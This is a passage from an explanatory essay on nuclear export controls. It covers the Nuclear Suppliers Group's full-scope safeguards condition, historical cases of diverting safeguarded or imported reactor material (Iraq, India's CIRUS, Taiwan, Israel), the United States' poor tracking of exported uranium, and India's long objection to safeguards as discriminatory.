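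The buyer does not have to join the NPT, because another full-scope safeguards agreement with the IAEA is enough. But the rule uses the treaty's categories, so India, Israel and Pakistan count as non-nuclear-weapon states regardless of any nuclear weapons they have built. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states can buy without accepting full-scope safeguards.

The text allows a safety exception. In exceptional cases, a supplier may sell to a country without full-scope safeguards if the transfer is essential for the safe operation of an existing facility that is under safeguards. A replacement part for an inspected reactor's emergency cooling system might qualify, but a new reactor would not. A supplier that intends to approve or refuse such a sale should inform the other suppliers and, if appropriate, consult them.

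The condition also exempted existing agreements and contracts, unlike the American law of 1978. The members only stressed the importance of making all supplies meet the condition. British officials recorded a presumption that this would happen as soon as possible, but the text set no deadline and left unclear how specific an old agreement had to be to qualify for the exemption. A supplier could therefore argue that a general promise of cooperation covered a reactor it had not yet sold. By 1994, Russia's dealings with India had raised this concern.

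The condition is a political commitment, not a treaty obligation. The text sets out what suppliers "should" do, provides no penalty for breaking the rule, and leaves export licensing to each government. Governments may add stricter conditions.

Full-scope safeguards would not have stopped Iraq, which was already an NPT member with a full-scope agreement when it hid its programme. The full-scope condition dealt with the older problem of countries that openly kept some of their plants closed to inspectors. The group's other main decision in Warsaw, to control exports of about 65 dual-use items, was a better response to Iraq. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) publicly called these controls the most important export control initiative of recent years, and the full-scope condition "a further major outcome".

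### Did supplier cartels slow the spread of weapons?

Gheorghe calls the NSG a cartel, meaning a group of sellers that agree on common terms so that buyers cannot play them off against one another. She argues that such a cartel needs great powers that can cooperate to restrain other suppliers, which is easiest with a single superpower and hardest with several rivals. To test this, she identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants.

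The pattern of proliferation fits her theory. Of the ten states that acquired nuclear weapons by 2014, seven did so by 1974, when suppliers competed freely. Two more followed between 1975 and 1990, when the United States and the Soviet Union were cooperating in the NSG. After 1990 North Korea acquired weapons and South Africa gave them up, so the number of nuclear-armed states did not change. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after the NSG began work.

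South Korea's case shows more clearly how the cartel worked. The country began looking for a way to build nuclear weapons after the United States announced in 1969 that it would reduce its forces abroad. It tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France and heavy-water reactors from Canada. The United States persuaded France to withdraw its offer in return for compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea cancelled the French deal. The United States also threatened to stop financing the reactors it had already sold. South Korea began to back down in January 1976. It had ratified the NPT in April 1975, while still seeking the Canadian reactors, and so accepted full-scope safeguards.

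Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, thinks the broader trend has simpler explanations. The NPT, regional treaties and norms against nuclear weapons all grew stronger over the same period, regardless of the balance of power. Suppliers also learned from India's test which technologies were too dangerous to share. Early suggests that the next 10 to 20 years could help show which explanation fits better, because Gheorghe predicts more proliferation as power spreads among several rivals. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, uses each supplier's strategic position to explain why some states give sensitive nuclear help.

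Stewart and Gheorghe also disagree about how well the group worked before 1991. Gheorghe describes a highly effective cartel, while Stewart describes an incomplete one that stopped meeting, did not require full-scope safeguards and could not respond to Pakistan's purchases. Both can be partly right, because members could refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants without meeting, but they needed a forum to deal with new methods of buying parts.

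This dispute affects how much credit the full-scope condition deserves. The number of countries seeking nuclear weapons, or the ability to build them quickly, began to fall in the early 1980s, so the common condition agreed in Warsaw a decade later cannot have started the decline. Gheorghe's evidence supports refusing to sell the most dangerous technology more strongly than it supports demanding access to a buyer's whole programme.

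There is little evidence that the 1992 condition changed the minds of countries that had refused full-scope safeguards. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and Argentina and Brazil signed a full-scope agreement with the IAEA that December, all before the Warsaw meeting. They may have expected the rule, since several suppliers had already announced it as national policy, but they also had their own political reasons. Algeria and Cuba accepted full-scope safeguards later, but India, Israel and Pakistan never have.

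The condition had a clearer effect on sellers. Gheorghe notes that Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and China, all once outside the group, eventually joined. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs states that after joining, China revised its export regulations to require full-scope safeguards. Each new member left buyers with one fewer place to seek easier terms. But North Korea and Iran both obtained enrichment technology from Pakistan, which remained outside the group.

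### The Nuclear Suppliers Group today

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has 48 participating governments, according to its presentation at the NPT review conference (NSG, 2026). The Zangger Committee still exists and has 39 members. The NSG's guidelines have one part for trigger-list items and another for dual-use goods. The full-scope condition is now in paragraphs 4 and 5 of the trigger-list part.

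All the members meet once a year. Between meetings, officials consult on policy, technical experts review the lists, and licensing and enforcement officers compare experiences. The group publishes agreed changes on its website each year and sends them to the IAEA every three years. The IAEA published the latest set on 21 April 2026. Each government can apply a change when the group announces it or wait for the IAEA to publish it, so members' rules can differ for a time.

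In the early 1990s, members also agreed to tell each other about refused sales. When a government denies a licence for a dual-use item, it notifies the others, which makes it harder for the buyer to get the item from a competitor that doesn't know about the refusal. The notices circulated too slowly at first, so members moved to a computerised system.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has debated who should belong since it began. The original members discussed inviting customers such as India and Pakistan in November 1975 but decided nothing. Before the 1991 meeting, a Russian diplomat again suggested including India and other major buyers. India now wants to join as a supplier without accepting full-scope safeguards. It was still seeking support in June 2026, when Slovakia reaffirmed a "constructive approach" to India's membership (Tribune, *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's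 Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*, 2026).

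## Did safeguards stop supplied material from being diverted?

No state is known to have built a nuclear weapon from imported material that was under inspection at the time, but this is a narrow success. Iraq planned to build one from such material, and several other states secretly made small amounts of plutonium in imported reactors that inspectors were visiting. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in an imported reactor that nobody had the right to inspect. South Africa and North Korea drew on foreign training but made their bomb material in their own plants, which item-specific safeguards did not cover.

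### Supplied goods under inspection

Iraq came closest to putting inspected material in a bomb. It was an NPT member with full-scope safeguards, and its Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad held highly enriched fuel from the Soviet Union and France. The Soviet fuel was for a research reactor that the Soviet Union had also supplied, and the French fuel was for the Osiraq complex, whose main reactor Israel bombed in 1981. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann thinks Iraq probably intended to use Osiraq for military purposes, as he writes in *Iran's Nuclear Program*.

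After invading Kuwait in August 1990, the Iraqi government ordered its scientists to extract the uranium from this fuel and make one bomb within months. IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year, and in November they found the fuel still there. The agency's deadline for detecting the loss of fresh highly enriched uranium is now one month, so visits six months apart gave Iraq plenty of time to divert the fuel between inspections.

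Allied bombing wrecked the site in January 1991, before Iraq had recovered any uranium from the fuel. Inspectors accounted for the fuel after the war and had it shipped to Russia. Inspections had not deterred the plan, and inspectors learned of it only in August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, the minister behind it, defected to Jordan. If the plan had gone ahead, they would probably have found the fuel missing on their next visit, but the bomb would have been nearly ready by then on Iraq's schedule. Iraq would probably have missed that schedule, because its engineers had not finished designing a weapon.

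Other misuse of inspected reactors was on a tiny scale. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had also secretly irradiated uranium in its Soviet-supplied reactor and separated a few grams of plutonium. In 1985 scientists at Romania's Pitești nuclear research centre, which had an American-supplied reactor, separated about a tenth of a gram of plutonium without telling the IAEA, although Romania had full-scope safeguards. The government that replaced Nicolae Ceaușescu disclosed the work in 1992 and invited inspectors to investigate. The IAEA's Board then informed the Security Council.

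Iran did something similar with the Tehran Research Reactor, which the United States had supplied when the two countries were allies. Fuhrmann reports that from 1988 to 1992 Iran secretly reprocessed fuel pellets it had irradiated there. The IAEA established this only in 2003, during an investigation that began after Iranian exiles revealed other hidden sites.

The tenth of a gram of plutonium that Romania separated was one eighty-thousandth of a significant quantity, far too little for a weapon. Inspectors counting fuel assemblies were unlikely to notice it. Still, the chemists had practised the step that turns spent fuel into bomb material. Fischer lists only Iraq and North Korea as countries the IAEA found violating their safeguards agreements up to the mid-1990s. Fischer leaves out Romania, perhaps because it reported itself.

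Taiwan's case was more serious because its reactor was much better suited to making plutonium. Canada supplied the Taiwan Research Reactor, a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor of the same type as India's CIRUS. The Taiwan reactor started up in 1973 under IAEA inspection. Taiwan also tried to buy reprocessing technology abroad and built a small reprocessing laboratory. In 1976, after American intelligence reports of secret reprocessing work, the United States got Taiwan's premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, to promise to stop, and then made Taiwan dismantle the laboratory.

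Taiwan later broke the promise. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at its nuclear research institute who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States with evidence that Taiwan was building a new plant for separating plutonium. The United States made Taiwan shut down the reactor and took back spent fuel. Taiwan gave way because it depended on the United States for reactor fuel and defence. There is no public evidence that Taiwan diverted enough plutonium for a weapon. Inspections made it difficult to remove spent fuel unnoticed, but Chang revealed what the fuel was for.

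### India's CIRUS reactor and the 1974 test

Canada offered India the CIRUS reactor as aid in 1955, and the two governments signed the agreement in April 1956, before the IAEA existed. The reactor, at Trombay near Bombay, followed a Canadian design, ran on natural uranium and produced 40 megawatts of heat. The United States sold India about 21 tons of heavy water for it.

India promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and made a similar promise to the United States about the heavy water. Neither promise came with inspections. India soon made the reactor's fuel from its own uranium, so Canada could not pressure it by withholding fuel.

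CIRUS started up in July 1960. At full power it could make roughly 9 kilograms of plutonium a year, a little more than one significant quantity. In the mid-1960s India opened a reprocessing plant at Trombay to separate the plutonium. India could then make material for a bomb, and no foreign inspector had the right to inspect the reactor, the plant or the plutonium.

The remaining obstacle was the word "peaceful". Indian officials argued that a country could use nuclear explosions for peaceful work such as excavation. Other countries took this idea seriously at the time. The United States was studying it, and the NPT offered its members a share in any benefits. But a device built for excavation could also be used as a weapon, and both suppliers told India that they did not count nuclear explosions as peaceful. American officials said this in November 1970, and Canada's prime minister, Pierre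 Trudeau, said it in a letter to Indira Gandhi in October 1971. Gandhi replied that there was no need to interpret the agreement for hypothetical situations.

On 18 May 1974, Indian scientists exploded a device containing several kilograms of plutonium from the CIRUS reactor in a shaft near Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. American intelligence had given no warning. The Indian government announced the test and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Raja Ramanna, one of the scientists who led the project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

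Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976. The United States responded more mildly and kept sending fuel to the Tarapur power station. The State Department at first denied that American material had been involved, and acknowledged only in 1976 that American heavy water had probably been in the reactor. The larger consequence was the London talks among suppliers.

Whether India had diverted anything depended on how one read its promise. Canada thought India had broken it, India denied this, and the agreement gave nobody the authority to decide. American law has since removed the ambiguity. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, lists the terms now required, including a guarantee that the buyer will not use the goods for "any nuclear explosive device". If a non-nuclear-weapon state detonates one anyway, the United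 States has the right to demand its goods back.

If CIRUS had had inspectors, they could have reported that spent fuel was going to the reprocessing plant and that plutonium was leaving it. They could not have stopped India, but India would have had to break an explicit rule while inspectors watched or find another source of plutonium. Its next large research reactor, the Indian-built Dhruva, did not start up until 1985. That suggests a delay of up to a decade, though India would surely have hurried if it had had no other reactor to use.

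### Norwegian heavy water in Israel

Israel's Dimona reactor also used heavy water from abroad. In 1959 Norway sold Israel 20 tonnes, which were shipped through Britain. Israel promised to use it peacefully, and Norway obtained the right to check. A Norwegian official checked once, in 1961, before the reactor was running and while the heavy water was still in storage.

France had meanwhile secretly helped Israel build the Dimona reactor and a reprocessing facility. Miller (2017) writes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that American intelligence did not learn of the weapons programme until a few years after it began, and tended to underestimate its progress through the 1960s. American scientists visited Dimona during that decade and reported no weapons work.

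Norway asked to inspect again after 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, gave details of Israel's weapons work to a British newspaper. Israel refused. In 1990 the two governments settled the matter by agreeing that Norway would take back about half of the heavy water. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so nobody outside its government can say for certain what the Norwegian heavy water helped make.

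Norway's written terms were stronger than Canada's, but Norway did not use them for 25 years, and by then it had nothing left to withhold. The United States had more influence over Israel but chose not to use much of it. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* describes Washington as tacitly accepting Israel's undeclared nuclear status to keep an important regional partner.

### Programmes that used foreign training

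Safeguards can track equipment and material, but not what an engineer has learned. Fuhrmann writes that civilian cooperation allowed North Korean scientists to train in the Soviet Union and South African scientists to train in the United States, and that this training later helped weapons programmes.

South Africa's American-supplied research reactor was under IAEA inspection, but the country made the uranium for its six bombs in its own enrichment plant, which was closed to inspectors. North Korea secretly built a reactor at Yongbyon. According to Miller, American intelligence detected the construction in 1982, two years after it began, and realised in 1984 that the reactor's size made it well suited to producing plutonium. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not formally notify the IAEA of the reactor until 1992. By then, the agency concluded, North Korea had probably made enough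 plutonium for one or two bombs.

Neither South Africa nor North Korea got its bomb material from an inspected import, but foreign training made the bomb easier to build in both countries. It is hard to say how much easier, because both pursued the bomb for many years and would probably have found other ways to train their scientists. Full-scope safeguards address part of this problem if the state declares what the trained engineers build or someone discovers it.

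### Could the United States find what it had exported?

The United States has to know where its material is to enforce its consent rights over reprocessing and transfers, but GAO found in 2011 that the United States often did not know.

In 1992 Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission 90 days to report on the location and use of all the highly enriched uranium the United States had exported. The commission compared American estimates with those of the countries and organisations holding the material. The figures matched in 22 cases and differed in 6, and in another 8 the partner did not answer in time. The agencies verified the location of 1,160 kilograms out of an estimated 17,500, or about 7 per cent. GAO describes the 17,500 kilograms in one place as the amount exported and in another as the amount still overseas in January 1993. Even if enriched to only 20 per cent, 17,500 kilograms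 would have contained 140 significant quantities.

The other 93 per cent was not necessarily missing. The commission said that a full reconciliation could take several more months, but nobody did one. By 2011 Department of Energy officials believed that more than 10,000 kilograms were in special reactor fuels in Germany, France and Japan, and that about 2,000 more were mainly in Euratom countries. The department had returned more than 1,240 kilograms to the United States. The 7 per cent figure therefore shows how poor American records were in 1993, and is not evidence of theft or diversion.

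The national database listed nuclear material that left the United States but not what happened to it afterwards. Fuel changes in composition in a reactor, and an operator may later reprocess it or send it to another country. Officials who ran the database told GAO that nobody should use it to estimate current stocks abroad.

Most American agreements allowed the United States to ask a partner for an inventory, but it compared inventories annually with only five partners and exchanged details for each facility with only one of them. Its annual report for Japan ran to 69 pages, while its report for Euratom, which then had 27 member states, was a single page of combined totals. American officials therefore could not tell which European country or plant held a given quantity of American plutonium.

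Australia, a large uranium exporter, does better by reconciling its accounts with every partner each year and reporting the results to its parliament. American officials told GAO that copying this would be a burden because the agreements apply in both directions. Australia would have to report on a few facilities holding American material, while the United States would have to report on hundreds holding Australian material.

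The IAEA could not fill the gap. Its inspectors check how much nuclear material a country has, but they do not record which supplier's conditions apply to it. This limit and the agency's confidentiality rules were drawbacks of handing inspections over to it in the 1960s. An international inspector can confirm that no plutonium is missing in Japan, but not that the American share is where the United States agreed it should be. This weakens the terms that depend on origin, such as consent to reprocessing and the right to demand material back. It does not make diversion to weapons much easier in a country with full-scope safeguards, because a bomb's worth of missing plutonium should show up in the accounts whoever supplied it.

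GAO also looked at protection against theft, which is separate from safeguards but depends on the same knowledge. None of the 27 agreements in force gave the United States a specific right to check how well a partner guarded its material, so American teams visited sites by invitation. They made 55 visits from 1994 to 2010. Sites met international guidelines on 27 visits and fell short on 21, and the results of the other 7 are unknown. At least 12 facilities that had received large amounts of highly enriched uranium had never been visited.

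Energy officials said the last theft of American nuclear material from a foreign site was in the 1970s, when somebody stole two rods of low enriched fuel. This is somewhat reassuring, but a government without a current inventory might not learn of a theft unless the host country reported it. The United States had never used its right to demand material back. It had also never used its right to apply other safeguards if the IAEA's failed, because officials had found no case in which the agency could not do its job.

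The gaps resulted partly from policy. Government Executive's *Energy officials can't account for plutonium loaned abroad* (2002) describes an earlier audit by the Energy Department's inspector general, which found that the department did not know the location or condition of sealed radioactive sources it had sent abroad from the 1950s to the 1970s. An official replied that knowing would be a good idea but "it is not the current policy of the U.S. government". In 2011 the Energy and State Departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected GAO's call for a full inventory. According to the Arms Control Association, all three considered comprehensive tracking unwarranted and impractical.

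In a later report, GAO found that the agencies had still not compiled an inventory of American plutonium overseas. ExchangeMonitor's *U.S. Fails To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material* (2015) reports that 11 sites with more than 3,500 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium had gone over 20 years without an American security visit.

### Do civilian sales make weapons programmes more likely?

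Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, examined whether civilian nuclear trade as a whole has made proliferation more common, which individual cases cannot show. He compared countries' participation in more than 2,000 bilateral agreements for civilian nuclear cooperation, signed between 1950 and 2000, with their later weapons activity, and added short case studies of India and Pakistan. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. He found the same pattern even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

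This is a correlation, and the causation could partly run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek reactors and training. Agreements are also an imperfect measure of help, because governments often sign them and then build nothing. Miller counts more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data that signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor.

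The following year, the journal published a set of replies, *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Kroenig's own research links a narrower kind of trade, the transfer of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs, to a higher chance of acquiring weapons. If most of the danger comes from those transfers, suppliers could keep selling ordinary reactors while refusing to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants, though if Fuhrmann is right, the reactor sales carry a risk too.

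Miller asked whether a country with a nuclear power programme is more likely to seek weapons than a country without one. He took each country in each year from 1954 to 2000 as one observation and recorded whether it had a power reactor and whether it began a weapons programme the following year. He used the following year to reduce the chance of mistaking a cause for an effect. He counted a programme as begun when the country took an important step towards a bomb, such as a cabinet decision. The table gives his results, with the number of programmes calculated from his percentages.

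| Country's situation | Observations | Weapons programmes begun | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| Neither | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

Countries with a working power reactor were slightly less likely than others to start a weapons programme. Countries with a power reactor either working or under construction were about two and a half times as likely as others to start one. A difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten, which does not meet the usual standard of one in twenty.

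Countries that build power reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which itself makes a bomb easier to build. Miller therefore used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an event while holding the others constant. He ran nine versions, using three measures of a power programme and different sets of controls. A power programme was associated with lower odds of seeking weapons in seven versions, but the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of the nine.

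Countries with nuclear power programmes, by the broadest measure, had 40 per cent higher odds of starting a weapons programme than countries without them, after controlling for wealth and industry. In the same model, countries with a basic industrial capacity had more than seven times the odds of those without it.

This evidence is weak, as Miller partly acknowledges, because very few countries have ever started a weapons programme. The broader comparison in the table depends on four programmes in countries with reactors. One of these is Iran's, which began when the country's power reactor project was at a standstill. Without Iran, the original difference is considerably smaller and much easier to attribute to chance. With so few cases, the data cannot rule out a moderate effect in either direction, but they make it hard to believe that power reactors have been a major cause of proliferation.

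The same problem affects Miller's second question, whether a power programme helps a country that is already trying to build a bomb. Four of the nine such countries with power programmes succeeded (44 per cent), as did three of the eight without (38 per cent). North Korea, which is counted among those without, is hard to classify because foreign companies began building power reactors there in 2002 and stopped the next year. Counting it as a country with a power programme would change the success rates to 50 and 29 per cent.

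Miller suggests two reasons why nuclear power programmes have not led to more weapons. These programmes attract inspectors and foreign intelligence, and they make a country easier to punish. When he wrote, 31 countries had working power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of power reactor. A country that sought a bomb could therefore lose its fuel supply and much of its electricity.

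The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Miller left out research reactors because he wanted to test the effect of power programmes. But CIRUS, Dimona, Osiraq and the Taiwan Research Reactor were all research reactors, at least officially, so his reassuring result does not apply to the type of reactor that caused most of the trouble. Fuhrmann included research reactors and training, but a measure that broad is almost certain to show some link with weapons. Miller calls such a test close to tautological, since no country can build a bomb without nuclear knowledge and equipment.

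Neither study tests safeguards directly by comparing inspected sales with uninspected ones. That comparison would be difficult because uninspected sales became rare after the 1960s and the countries that obtained them were unusual in other ways.

### Diversions that nobody can count

A government that decides not to divert fuel because inspectors would notice has no reason to say so. Successful deterrence therefore looks the same as a lack of interest. Most countries that bought reactors never tried to build a bomb. Inspection may have influenced some of them, but that record alone does not show which.

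The count also excludes any diversions that went undetected. The cases in Romania and Iran came to light years later and partly by luck, which suggests that other small experiments may have stayed hidden. A large diversion would be harder to hide for decades, since it would usually lead to a weapon or leave a gap in the nuclear material accounts.

The states that did build bombs are more informative, because each paid for a separate route to bomb material. India had the inspected Tarapur station but used plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. Pakistan had an inspected Canadian power reactor at Karachi but relied on a secret centrifuge plant. Israel had an inspected American research reactor at Nahal Soreq but built another reactor at Dimona. South Africa and North Korea also had inspected research reactors and made their bomb material elsewhere.

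Factors other than inspection may also have prevented diversion. The reactor at Nahal Soreq was too small to make much plutonium, and Pakistan had trouble getting a reprocessing plant, partly because the United States worked to block the sale. But the Karachi reactor used natural uranium and heavy water, a combination well suited to making plutonium, and Tarapur was far larger than CIRUS. Inspectors were probably at least part of the reason these governments did not divert material from their imported power reactors.

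The second route did not always need a reactor. Miller cites research by Scott Kemp showing that a country with fairly modest technical skills could build its own centrifuges, and that most countries that did so escaped detection at the time. Iraq turned to secret enrichment after Israel bombed its Osiraq reactor. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and judged that the country would depend on getting a large reactor from abroad. Watching imported reactors closely could therefore give a false sense of security.

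A state can also end inspections when it is ready. North Korea froze its plutonium programme under a 1994 agreement with the United States, and IAEA inspectors monitored about 8,000 spent fuel rods at Yongbyon. In December 2002 North Korea removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. It left the NPT the next month, reprocessed the fuel, and tested a bomb in 2006. The fuel was North Korea's own, but a state could do the same with imported fuel. The safeguards gave the warning they were designed to give, but other governments failed to act on it in time.

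## Why did India and other states call the system discriminatory?

India helped write the IAEA's founding statute and then spent decades opposing the inspections it authorised. The United States and seven friendly governments had drafted the statute. After other countries complained that they had too little say, the eight invited India, Brazil, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union to help revise it in Washington from February to April 1956.

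India voted for the revised statute but recorded three reservations about safeguards, according to the chief American negotiator's confidential *Report of the Chairman United States Delegation to the Working Level Meeting* (Wadsworth, 1956). It wanted the agency's right to enforce safeguards to come from its agreement with each recipient and not from the statute, which Wadsworth thought would weaken the agency's position in negotiating those agreements. It did not want recipients to have to account for source material, such as natural uranium. It also objected to a clause that let the agency require recipients to hand over plutonium they did not need for approved projects. The Americans were bargaining too, and when the Indian delegate challenged them to say how much nuclear material they would give the agency, they declined. Wadsworth advised holding back the full amount until the safeguards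 had proved adequate.

India did win one lasting change in Washington. Fischer credits India with the phrase that limits the agency's safeguards rights to those "relevant to the project or arrangement", which kept safeguards item-specific.

More than 80 states took part in the full conference in New York that autumn. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's nuclear programme, attacked the plutonium clause because it would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna", the agency's future Board of Governors, dominate the countries the agency helped. France and Switzerland found a compromise that let a state keep the plutonium it needed for research and for reactors it already had or was building, under continuing safeguards, and deposit only the excess. India failed to get natural uranium exempted. It also opposed safeguards on successive generations of material, arguing that a country that started its programme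 with the agency's help would never be free of inspectors.

### The campaign against the 1961 rules

The statute left the details of inspection to later rules, so India could reopen the argument. When Japan asked the agency for uranium in 1959, India said that a simple promise not to divert it should be enough. In the debate over the first rulebook, India and the United Arab Republic (Egypt) led an opposition that included other developing countries and the Soviet bloc.

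In 1960 India, Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), Afghanistan, Burma and Indonesia submitted a joint resolution to the agency's General Conference. Ozga describes it as an attempt to replace the proposed controls with a voluntary system that each state would run for itself. Canada's delegate complained that the opponents were trying to "rehash the validity of safeguards" when the statute had already settled the question. The resolution failed, and so did a revised version that India and Ceylon submitted to the Board in January 1961.

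The opponents still got weaker rules, which did not cover reprocessing plants and applied safeguards to the first generation of plutonium but not to later ones. India lost its most powerful ally when the Soviet Union changed its policy in 1963, and later rules closed most of these gaps.

### "Only the buyers are inspected"

India and its allies objected first that countries that needed help had to accept inspectors. A country that could build its own reactors, or that sold them to others, did not have to admit anyone. At the 1956 conference, several developing countries likened this to colonialism.

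American and British officials knew the complaint had some merit. Ozga's archival research shows that they wanted the agency to control every nuclear project in countries without nuclear weapons, but dropped the idea because they expected other governments to find it too unequal. The United States had no intention of accepting meaningful inspection of its own civilian plants, and Britain ran its civilian and military programmes together. The State Department argued that more countries would accept controls if the United States accepted some itself, but the government did not act on this at the time.

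Suppliers could reply that a seller may set its own terms and a buyer that dislikes them can decline. This argument works well for a contract between two governments but less well for rules made by an international agency that buyers had also joined, especially when only a few countries had reactors to sell. Representative Craig Hosmer offered another defence at a 1962 hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, asking whether a country that took on the burden of leadership should not be exempt from suspicion. Henry Smyth, the American representative at the IAEA, called this "perfectly logical" but added that logic does not always decide such matters. India would probably have rejected even the logic, since a buyer could also claim good intentions.

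By then the United States had voluntarily begun opening a few of its own reactors to inspectors. This weakened the complaint about civilian plants, but the inspections did not cover the weapons programmes.

### "The weapons of the powerful go untouched"

India's representatives argued that civilian and military nuclear work could not be separated. They said the agency might accidentally help military programmes if it spread nuclear know-how while ignoring weapons. India's own test in 1974 later showed that they were right. Romania's delegate held that safeguards could not really work while the main producers of bomb material stayed outside the system, and several Soviet allies wanted disarmament to come first.

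The suppliers' best answer was that insisting on equal rules would have left the world with none, as the failed talks of the 1940s suggested. Ozga concludes that the officials who settled for less knew the system was flawed but thought it better than nothing. The suppliers were probably right about weapons, since neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was going to give up its own to satisfy India. But equal rules were impossible partly because the suppliers refused them, so they could not fairly present the inequality as something outside their control.

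Inspections also benefit a buyer's neighbours. Pakistan was safer if inspectors could confirm that plutonium from a reactor India had imported had not gone into bombs, however many bombs the United States had. India benefited less from inspections because the neighbour it feared most was China, which had no inspectors and tested a bomb in 1964. Senator Albert Gore acknowledged the problem at a hearing in September 1963, describing India as standing "in the shadow of an aggressive danger from China".

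### "Safeguards preserve a commercial lead"

Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, made the economic argument before the statute negotiations began. In a 1954 speech to parliament, reproduced by the Permanent Mission of India to the UN (1954), he said that atomic energy mattered far more to poor countries than to rich ones. He argued that if the rich countries held all the powers, they might stop its use everywhere because they needed it less.

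India's delegates objected to particular rules on this ground. They said safeguards on natural uranium would favour countries with their own deposits, because a country without any would have to import uranium and accept inspectors. They also wanted inspection and accounting to place no burden on the state. The United States and Britain answered that uranium could be diverted if nobody had to account for it, and that the agency needed some way to stop countries from stockpiling plutonium.

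Rich countries shared some of these fears. In 1956 Switzerland, with support from West Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, won an amendment limiting the agency's review of nuclear plant designs. The agency could check that a plant served no military purpose, was safe and could be inspected, but it could not judge whether the country ought to have it. This helped protect countries against the kind of control Nehru had feared.

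There is little sign that inspection itself held back India's nuclear industry. At the 1963 hearing, an American official said the station India was buying at Tarapur would have the largest reactors in Asia. The economic argument against suppliers' power to stop deliveries is much stronger, and India soon experienced that power.

### "Allies get easier terms"

The United States let Euratom's members inspect themselves, and buyers elsewhere noticed. Unequal treatment continued long after the 1950s. Some agreements require a buyer to get American consent before reprocessing spent fuel that came from the United States or passed through an American reactor. Until 2010, only Japan and Euratom's members had received that consent in advance, according to Harvey's *The U.S.-India Reprocessing Agreement and Its Implications*. Other countries had to request it case by case.

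A supplier could justify this for the later period because Japan and most of Euratom's members had accepted full-scope safeguards, while India had not. That defence does not work for 1958, when no state had full-scope safeguards and Euratom won its terms for political and commercial reasons.

India had also benefited from unequal treatment at times. It had obtained the CIRUS reactor from Canada without inspections, and its agreement for Tarapur gave it favourable terms that few other buyers received.

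### Terms that changed after the sale: the Tarapur dispute

The Tarapur Atomic Power Station, on the coast north of Bombay, has two American boiling-water reactors, made by General Electric, with a combined output of about 380 megawatts. The United States offered a loan of up to $80 million to build it. India and the United States signed the agreement for cooperation on 8 August 1963, and it was to run for 30 years from that October.

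The central bargain concerned fuel. The agreement, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971), committed the United States to sell India all the enriched uranium the station needed, up to a net 14,500 kilograms of uranium-235. In return, India gave up the freedom to buy fuel elsewhere, promising to run the station only on American fuel and the plutonium made from it. James Ramey of the US Atomic Energy Commission told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that this was the first agreement under a new policy of assuring foreign buyers a long-term supply.

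India also obtained wording that softened the inequality between inspector and inspected:

- The safeguards article covers equipment as well as fuel, but India had its dissent written into it. It accepted safeguards on the reactors only because the American fuel would bring inspectors there anyway. Ozga's statement that the agreement safeguarded the fuel and not the equipment is closer to India's reading than to the text.
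- The United States guaranteed that it would not use any plutonium it acquired from Tarapur for weapons, and it was prepared to let the IAEA check this on American soil.
- Both governments agreed in principle to bring in the IAEA later. If they could not agree on terms, either could end the agreement, but the United States could do so only if its other partners had widely accepted IAEA inspection or similar provisions.

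The last of these protected India against being singled out. India could also delay the IAEA's arrival until the station had run reliably at full power. In the negotiations, India had wanted to leave room for a continuing American role while the agency's system was being tried out, although American officials wanted the IAEA to take primary responsibility. India's position is hard to reconcile with a purely principled objection to inspection by a supplier.

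The IAEA took over on 27 January 1971 under a trilateral agreement. The first list of items under safeguards included about 83 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, containing 1,865 kilograms of uranium-235, or 25 significant quantities. The inspections seem to have caused little trouble. Shivanand (1993), a report for the magazine *Business India*, describes inspectors tracking the fuel from assembly to storage with the help of two cameras, and says the arrangement had worked up to then.

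#### The fight over fuel

India's 1974 test did not use material from the Tarapur power station, and the United States kept supplying the station. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 then caused a dispute by requiring full-scope safeguards, which India refused.

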